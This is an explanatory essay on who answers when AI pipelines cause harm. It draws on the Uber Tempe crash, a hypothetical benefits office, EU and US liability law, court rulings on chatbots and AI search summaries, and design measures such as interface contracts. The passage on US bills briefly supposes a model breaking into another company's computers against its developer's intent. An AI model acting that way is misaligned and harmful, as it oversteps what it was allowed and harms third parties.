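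Managers now often hear that they should name an owner. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a survey of 29 AI experts by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, in which 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. The article reporting the survey recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system so that responsibility remains shared. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations and notes that naming someone is far easier than arranging shared responsibility. An organisation might therefore name someone who had little influence on the result, without making the shared arrangement.

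### The moral crumple zone

A person named as owner can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology at the operator's expense.

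One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. At one point, one pilot was pushing his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and the controls gave neither any sign of what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, so the pilots did make a fatal mistake. American news reports concentrated on that mistake, and a typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the part.

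Aviation has had named owners for decades. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation, and it has stayed the same while software has taken over much of the flying. Elish adds that, under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has met its specification and only the pilot can have failed. The benefits office's suppliers could make the same argument about a caseworker, since all four components passed their tests.

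Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. A newspaper blamed a "computer mistake" in its headline. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of the malfunction. The accidents also became public only about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

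### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what was in effect a pipeline in which sensors detected objects, software classified them and predicted their paths, and further software planned the car's movements.

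The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, which would have been enough time to stop. It then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the left lane |
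| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the system treated the woman as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which could have shown that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

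At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such emergencies, the system suppressed braking for one second so that it could check whether the danger was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake hard. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

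When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the braking the system was allowed to use still could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo also had a factory-built system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. It would have warned the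 driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

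Uber had made this inattention more likely. About five months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. People are poor at monitoring automation and become less attentive the more reliably it works. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

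### Who took the blame

By the ordinary causal test, the crash had several causes. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and Volvo's braking system might have. Uber simulated the crash with revised software that keeps an object's earlier positions and allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In the simulation, the car started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

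Of these causes, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed five contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and all six of its recommendations went to organisations and public authorities.

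Arizona's criminal justice system assigned fault only to the operator. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish, writing before the NTSB had finished its investigation, saw signs of a moral crumple zone. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. But the operator could have braked at any time, and she broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. She meets both Thompson's causal and volitional tests of responsibility for failing to watch the road.

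The operator's fault does not excuse the people who removed the second operator or left the recordings unwatched, because blaming her does not reduce the blame they deserve. They also had powers she lacked. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that Uber's and Volvo's systems could run together. The operator could have turned on Volvo's system only by taking over the driving herself.

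### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Moral crumple zones can also form without a dramatic accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI systems that make or inform decisions. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, took place at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers compared who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

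- In healthcare, AI systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies in scans. The six clinicians still made the final decision and answered for it.
- In finance, AI systems approved or refused loans. The five bank employees had to explain these decisions to customers.
- In management, AI systems drew up work schedules or recommended whom to hire. The five workers were expected to follow the output.

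Lee and colleagues call the bank employees' situation an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because they remained accountable for decisions that the AI system now made. According to SmarterArticles, one employee said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The employees also needed a way to report circumstances that the system could not detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. One of the workers in management said that choosing something other than the system's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". A worker may therefore have the formal power to overrule a system but find that power hard to use.

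With so few participants, the study can't show how common these situations are. Each kind of role also came from a different sector, so the effects of role and sector are hard to separate. The study included no interviews with the managers who had bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions.

SmarterArticles also describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. It suggests that a duty to explain AI decisions tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer when employees could not keep learning from the people they explained the decisions to. An owner may similarly start to defend the pipeline instead of checking it, because they must answer for every mistake they find.

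These studies concern one system and one worker at a time. A 2026 article in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade" in longer workflows of AI agents, in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step. The article offers a conceptual framework and does not measure how often this happens. In the benefits office, the Assessor's supplier relies on the Matcher, the Collector's supplier relies on the Assessor, and a caseworker who must explain the letter relies on all of them. If the office names the caseworker as owner, it assigns the whole result to the last person in the chain, who made none of the decisions that produced it.

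### What makes ownership fair

If an organisation wants an owner who can't plead ignorance or compulsion, the two excuses in Thompson's volitional test, it must give that person knowledge and power. The owner must accept the role before the system starts work, so that they have both in time to prevent harm.

To understand the whole system, the owner must know what each component receives and passes on, what its supplier assumed, and what happens to the people affected, but not how each component works inside. Four separate test reports don't provide this information. The owner doesn't need to have it already if they can order someone to find out. An owner who could have asked but chose not to can't use ignorance as an excuse, because owners could then escape responsibility by learning as little as possible.

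The owner must have the power, time and money to halt the pipeline and have its faults repaired. They must also be able to use that power in practice. An owner who risks their career by stopping the letters for a week has less power than they appear to have on paper.

An owner should accept the role before any harm occurs, because someone named only afterwards had no chance to prevent it as owner. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) warn in *What's my role?* that an operator can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. They propose that organisations set out everyone's safety tasks and duties early in a system's life, which also protects people who can later show that they did their part with care. Acceptance means little if the person could not refuse or did not know what the role involved, and it can't make up for a lack of knowledge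 or power.

A person must meet these conditions to be fairly named as owner, but people can be to blame for their own part in a harm without having accepted responsibility for the whole. Uber's operator knew she had to watch the road, was able to do so and had taken a job that required it, so it was fair to hold her responsible for not watching. But she did not meet the conditions for being held responsible for the car's design or Uber's staffing.

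### Three candidates at the benefits office

Suppose the office considers a caseworker, the buyer and the office head as possible owners.

The **caseworker** talks to claimants who dispute a demand. She may be the first to notice that many of them had irregular earnings, but she has never seen the specifications and can't cancel a letter. If she were named the pipeline's owner, she would be in much the same position as the bank employees, and probably worse off, since she would have to answer for the decisions as well as explain them. If the office let her suspend any disputed demand and showed her how the pipeline calculated it, she could fairly answer for how she handles each dispute, but still not for the method that produces the demands.

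The **buyer** chose the four products and negotiated the contracts. He could have compared the specifications and required the Matcher's supplier to label its figure as an average. He is responsible for how he did that work, even if he later changes jobs. But after signing the contracts, he may never hear of a complaint, and he has no authority over the letters. Naming him as owner would be fair only if the office kept him in charge of the pipeline after the purchase.

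The **office head** may know less about the components than the buyer and less about the claimants than the caseworker. But she is the best of the three candidates because she can get the knowledge she lacks and act on it. She can order her staff to compare the specifications, ask the caseworkers what claimants tell them, and stop the letters the same day. The office should make her the owner before the launch. If a ministry has already fixed the method and forbidden her to change it, she should refuse the role, and it should go to someone at the ministry who has the power to change the method.

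Naming her also carries the risk that Thompson saw in leaders who accept "full responsibility". Her apology could end the inquiry before anyone learns why the Matcher's figure had no label. Her job should therefore include finding out who did what and publishing the answer. Even when nobody is to blame for a wrong demand, she has to explain the mistake to the claimant and make sure the office gives a refund.

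## Who answers under the law?

If the benefits office refuses to refund the 4,000, the claimant can go to court. Courts often deal with harms that nobody can trace to one person's mistake, and several legal doctrines let them make someone pay anyway.

### Liability without finding the faulty part

Under strict liability, a person must pay for a harm even if they were not at fault. The classic example is the keeper of a wild animal, who must pay if it bites someone, no matter how strong the cage was. Product liability is a little less strict. The victim must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

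Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, an English case from 1951, a man lost the use of his hand after a hospital operation on two stiff fingers. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had been careless. The Court of Appeal held the hospital authority liable anyway, because it employed all of them and had no explanation that cleared them of carelessness.

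The benefits office could be vicariously liable for wrongs committed by its technicians and purchasing staff. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal person, and a component isn't one, so its user can't be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer is also generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, so Cassidy would have had a harder case if four separate firms had treated his hand. The office's four suppliers are independent contractors.

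Joint and several liability applies when several parties are liable for the same harm. The victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party must then recover the others' shares. Suppose a court holds the suppliers of the Matcher, the Assessor and the Collector liable for the claimant's 4,000 and sets their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%. The Matcher's supplier is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

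| Rule | Claimant receives | Assessor's supplier pays | Collector's supplier pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier owes only its own share | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Joint and several liability | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

The second row assumes that the two solvent suppliers split the missing 2,000 in the ratio of their shares, 3 to 2. The claimant can collect all 4,000 from the Assessor's supplier without waiting for the two to agree on this split. That supplier then has to pursue the Collector's supplier for 1,600, and the two must settle any argument about Shapley values or degrees of blame between themselves. However, the claimant must first establish that each supplier she sues is liable at all.

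### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A component can be any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it.

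The directive would not help the claimant recover her 4,000, because a wrong bill is a purely financial loss. The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, loss of private data, and the financial losses that follow from these.

It would help a patient with a physical injury. Imagine a private clinic that buys components from different suppliers and connects them to calculate drug doses. The first component reports a patient's weight as 154, meaning pounds, and the second reads this as 154 kilograms. At 2 milligrams per kilogram, she should receive 140 milligrams, but she receives 308 and suffers kidney damage. Every component has met its contract, as in the benefits office.

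Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling, its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. The pipeline is clearly defective by this standard, because a patient is entitled to expect a dose that fits her weight. The pipeline's manufacturer is therefore liable even if no component is defective.

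A component can also be defective even if it met its contract, because defectiveness depends on safety. A court might find a program unsafe if it passes medical data to other software without stating the unit of measurement. The program's maker and the manufacturer of the whole system would then be jointly and severally liable. If no component is defective, the component makers owe the patient nothing under the directive.

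A component maker also escapes liability if it proves that the finished product is defective because of its design or its manufacturer's instructions. Following a specification can therefore be a complete legal defence, even where it is a weak moral excuse.

The manufacturer of the whole product has fewer ways to avoid liability. It is liable for the defective components it built in, it owes victims the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm, and it can't exclude its liability to them by contract. After paying, it can seek reimbursement from the component makers, unless it has waived this right against a small software company. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or an update within their control. A supplier that changes its online model can therefore be liable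 for harm the change causes.

### Proving a defect in a pipeline

The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This could be a serious obstacle, since even specialists with full transcripts often fail to identify the decisive step. The Product Liability Directive lowers it in several ways:

- Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
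- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

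The defendant can rebut each presumption, but if the whole pipeline has a manufacturer, the patient does not have to identify which component failed.

A manufacturer is still not liable for a defect that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made impossible to discover. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant, so this defence would fail for a confusion of pounds and kilograms. It has a better chance if a failure arises only after several language models have responded to one another over many steps, and no available test would have revealed it. Member states may exclude the defence, though new exclusions must be limited to specific kinds of products and serve the public interest.

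### When the user assembles the pipeline

The clinic built its pipeline from separate products, so nobody sold it the finished pipeline. The Product Liability Directive treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. If a court regards the connected programs as one product, the clinic is liable to its patient as its manufacturer.

A public office, however, may be exempt from liability under the directive. A manufacturer is exempt if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the directive defines "putting into service" as a product's first use in the course of a commercial activity. A benefits office could argue that it doesn't recover overpayments commercially. If a court agreed, the office would not be liable even if its demands had made someone ill. The suppliers did sell their components commercially, but a victim could sue them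 only over a defect in a particular component.

The claimant can instead challenge the demand itself, since a public authority needs a legal basis for the debts it raises. In Australia, Deanna Amato challenged a Robodebt demand in *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019). The government conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared that the averaged income figures could not justify the debt. Amato did not have to prove which official or program had made the mistake.

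People harmed by a private company may have no such route if their loss is purely financial. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These victims therefore depend on each country's contract and negligence law, under which they may have to show who was careless.

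### Providers, deployers and tool suppliers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides companies into providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

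The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A Matcher that always divides by twelve probably doesn't do this, and neither did Robodebt, which ran on fixed rules. The office's pipeline probably counts as an AI system because it also contains language models. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the Act does not require commercial activity for putting a system into service, so an office that develops a pipeline and runs it under its own name can be both its provider and its deployer.

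Article 25 of the Act determines when a company further down the supply chain takes over the provider's role. Suppose the office buys an assistant for sorting post and uses it to reclaim benefits. The new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the office becomes its provider. Gardhouse and colleagues report that an amendment adopted in June 2026 specifies the help the original provider must then give: technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and access for tests.

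The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. It could then sell a widely useful component and leave the buyer to discover its limitations alone. But under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a disclaimer would not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials indicated that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

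Gardhouse and colleagues consider the many-hands problem hardest where companies have no role under the Act. Third parties often develop or maintain the tools that AI agents depend on, but they are neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts between these third parties and the providers of high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for those contracts. In the benefits office, the company that runs the database of employers' records could be such a third party. It might know that the records contain only annual totals, but it could withhold this unless a contract required it to disclose it.

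They also object that the Act expects companies to manage risks using their suppliers' disclosures, which are not enough when agents from several companies interact. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling what companies already report in the AI Office or another central body. This might have exposed a confusion over "monthly income" if the reports had described data formats in enough detail, but somebody at the AI Office would still have had to compare the reports.

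Private people can't sue under the AI Act, so even a clear breach does not entitle a victim to compensation under it. Regulators can fine a company or order it to withdraw a system. A breach could still help the clinic's patient prove a claim under the Product Liability Directive, which requires courts to presume a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements. The court would have to treat the broken rule as one of those requirements.

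### California's law and the federal bills

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot use the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule applies from 1 January 2026.

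AB 316 prevents companies from using the computer as a scapegoat, but it does little about the problem of many hands. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The Assessor's supplier could not blame the Assessor's autonomy, but it could blame the Matcher's supplier and the office. The law also creates no new duty, so a plaintiff must still establish liability on another ground, such as a lack of ordinary care.

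Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that concern frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models:

- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would have government evaluators test models inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
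- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The **FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards, but would use independent organisations to evaluate models.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft from September, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would have overridden state AI laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" and promised civil penalties for violations. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

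The SAFE AI Act's liability rule suits a single powerful model that does something its developer did not intend, such as breaking into another company's computers. It would probably not cover the demand for 4,000, because the Matcher and the Assessor are not frontier models and the Collector's language model wrote exactly the letter it was instructed to write.

Other proposals concern lawsuits more directly. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private people sue their developers, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would treat frontier models as products and allow joint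 and several liability along the supply chain. This proposal comes closest to addressing the problem of many hands, but it too starts from a frontier model that caused harm, and a state would first have to adopt it.

### When a company speaks through its AI

Courts have had less trouble holding companies responsible when they present an AI system's output to the public as their own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, posted on another page of the same website, did not allow this. When he asked for the reduced fare, Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

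A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. The tribunal did not need to know who had built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. However, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the airline had given it little evidence.

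A case closer to the problem of many hands is LG München I (2026), in which a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI summaries of search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a German publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. According to the judgment of 28 May, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies, and the first source cited did not mention the publisher.

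Search engines in Germany are usually liable for other people's pages only after they learn of an obvious violation. The court refused to apply this rule to Google's AI summary. It held that the summary was Google's own statement because it drew conclusions that appeared in none of the sources and because only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. Google argued that users know they must check AI answers against the links, but the court replied that a chance to check a false statement does not excuse whoever makes it.

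The court also noted that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, since none of them had made the false claim. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious ones would have no adequate protection. The judges treated this gap as a reason to hold the operator of the whole system liable. They ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. German law does not require fault for such an order.

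The ruling may not last. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that Google was set to appeal. A Berlin court had also taken a very different view of the same feature on 1 June. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. EU trade mark law requires that the defendant actively used the mark and had control over that use. The court held that Google did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's content.

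Different laws explain part of the disagreement, since a company can make a statement without using a trade mark. But the courts also differ on whether an operator controls what its AI writes. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, counts rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as agreeing with Munich's and concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output. That conclusion seems premature while the Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

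### Pipelines with and without a legal answerer

Whether someone is clearly liable depends more on whether one company sold the whole system, used it in its business or communicated through it than on how many companies contributed. It also depends on the kind of harm.

| Pipeline | Harm | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells it as a finished product in the EU | Physical injury | The seller, as manufacturer of the whole |
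| A company assembles it for its own business in the EU | Physical injury | That company, probably, as manufacturer for its own use |
| A company presents its output to the public | False statement | Usually that company, though the German law is unsettled |
| A public authority uses it to make decisions | Unlawful demand | The authority, which must defend the demand in court |
| A company uses it on people with whom it has no contract | Purely financial loss | Unclear; often only someone whom the victim can show to be careless |
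| Nobody assembled it commercially | Any | Nobody for the whole |

The situation in the last row can occur in an ordinary home. Suppose a woman buys an AI controller for her gas heater from one company and an AI controller for her ventilation from another. Both learn to reduce her energy bill. The heater controller runs the heater at night, when she has told it she wants the house warm, and the ventilation controller turns off the fans then to save electricity. Carbon monoxide builds up and injures her. She connected the two products herself and not as a business, so the combination has no manufacturer who is liable to her.

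Under the Product Liability Directive, she would have to show that at least one controller was defective on its own. She has a good argument if its maker could have foreseen that people would use it alongside the other kind. If neither maker could have foreseen the effect, she may have no claim. Member states may compensate such victims through a public or industry scheme, but the directive does not require them to.

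## What must be arranged in advance so that someone can answer?

An owner who takes over the benefits office's pipeline after the first wrong demand can apologise and give a refund, but she can't recover records that nobody kept or enforce terms that nobody wrote. Thompson therefore wanted organisations to make people responsible for the organisation's design before anything goes wrong, which he called prospective design responsibility.

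### Thompson's overseers

Many large failures come from the way an organisation is built. Thompson warned that trying to blame whoever built it runs into the problem of many hands again. An organisation's structure is the product of many decisions, and failures to decide, by different people over a long time. Some of them have left, and the people who knew about a defect may not have been the people with the power to fix it.

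Thompson proposed studying past failures mainly to prevent new ones. Investigators would first separate individuals' mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation would then appoint overseers to monitor that structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglected this duty, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many people had contributed to the failure itself. An overseer would answer only for this duty, which others can check and which is much narrower than responsibility for a whole oil spill. Thompson wanted the investigators to be accountable too.

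Overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead compulsion or ignorance. People who are both are hard to find, since those who know an organisation best often have friends in it. Thompson's example is the American agency that regulated offshore drilling before the Gulf oil spill of 2010. It had to promote drilling as well as keep it safe, and he thought promotion would probably have taken priority even if its top officials had not been corrupt. The government later split the agency into three. Thompson also favoured a citizens' advisory council, because experts on drilling tend to share the industry's outlook.

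He found it ironic that his remedy for many hands was to add more of them, although the new hands would only do oversight. He generally preferred overseers of equal rank, with rules about who has priority in a conflict, because a hierarchy raises the question of who oversees the one at the top.

Thompson called his cases illustrative sketches, and they don't test the proposal. One shows how the proposal can fail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but never gave the post the authority it needed over budgets and staff.

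The head of the benefits office is under pressure to recover money, so she would be a poor overseer of her own pipeline. The office could appoint a reviewer whose career doesn't depend on recoveries and who can read every specification and talk to the caseworkers. The head would answer for the demands, and the reviewer for checking the arrangements behind them.

### An interface contract for the Reader and the Matcher

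An interface contract specifies what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output if those assumptions hold. The office's supply contracts described each component's task but not its assumptions. A contract between the Reader and the Matcher could look like this:

| | The Reader guarantees | The Matcher checks before it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Each figure covers one named calendar month | The employer's figure covers the same month |
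| Meaning | The figure is what the claimant declared for that month | The employer's figure is what the claimant actually earned that month, not an average |
| Empty box | The output is "blank", never 0 | Both figures are numbers |
| Changes | The supplier announces any change to these terms 30 days ahead | The office has approved this version of the Reader |

If a check fails, the Matcher sends nothing to the Assessor and returns the case to the office with the reason.

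For the claimant who received the bill for 4,000, the Reader reports 0 for May. The employer's record shows 12,000 for the whole year, so the check on the period fails. Dividing that total by twelve would give a figure for May, but the figure would fail the check on meaning because it is an average. The office would ask for payslips and learn that she owes nothing.

Writing the contract may reveal the problem before the pipeline processes any cases. Whoever writes "the same month" has to ask where the employer's monthly figures will come from, and the office has none. The suppliers could then agree on an output that the data support. If the annual total is 12,000 and the claimant declared nothing while on benefit, her undeclared earnings in those months are between 0 and 12,000, so her debt is between 0 and 6,000. The three claimants with this annual total, who owe 0, 4,000 and 6,000, all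 fall within that range. The range gives the office reason to ask the claimant about her earnings, but not enough information to bill her.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 framework for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, recommends a simpler version called a structured handoff. Agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In the framework's example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If it had received a form with the airport and cabin class left empty, it would have stopped and asked for those details.

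A form alone would not have helped the benefits claimant, because the field for monthly income already contained a figure, 1,000. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that two organisations can fill in the same field, such as "deadline", and mean different things by it. They recommend that organisations also agree on a vocabulary and on an authoritative way to settle disputes about it.

They rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures. They cite Cemri and colleagues' count of faults between agents, which shows that such faults are common but not how much structured handoffs reduce them.

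### Components without a precise specification

An interface contract helps assign responsibility only if people can tell when a component has broken it. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that components trained on data often have no specification precise enough for this. They contrast the photo-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied with a tax program that computes income, then deductions, and then produces the text of the return. In the tax program, each step's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies in the income step.

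Developers used machine learning for captioning because nobody can write down what makes a caption correct. They measure how often the system does well on test data and expect some bad captions, so a single bad caption does not breach any standard.

The Matcher and the Assessor resemble the tax program. The Reader is a harder case. A form usually contains a definite figure, but the Reader's contract allows errors in 5% of cases, so one misread form is not a breach. No contract could list all the ways the Collector's letters can be clear or confusing.

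Kästner and colleagues don't think this makes learned components unique. Most conventional software has only informal or incomplete specifications, and even well-described programs can interfere with each other. In their example, one blog plugin replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather marker, although each plugin works as described.

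They suggest partial specifications, which might cover a model's goal, the assumptions behind its training data, or properties that every output must have. The office could require every letter from the Collector to repeat the Assessor's amount exactly, explain the calculation and include a telephone number. A short program could check all three before each letter goes out. The supplier would clearly be in breach if the telephone number was missing, even though nobody could define a good letter.

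Language models have since eased this limit but not removed it. Developers can now describe a task in ordinary words and have the model fill in a form, so a program can check more of what passes between components. But Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what people mean by an instruction and how an agent interprets it in practice. They also report that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents with broad tasks, because nobody can list everything such agents might do. Organisations usually respond by narrowing the task, which makes the component easier to specify but leaves more connections between components to check.

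### Records of each handoff

When something goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell from an incomplete record which agent caused it. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action, message and intermediate output, with a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. They expect better records to help even when the decisive step is unclear from a complete log. However, automated methods often identify the wrong step in full transcripts. If the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, there is no decisive step to find in the log.

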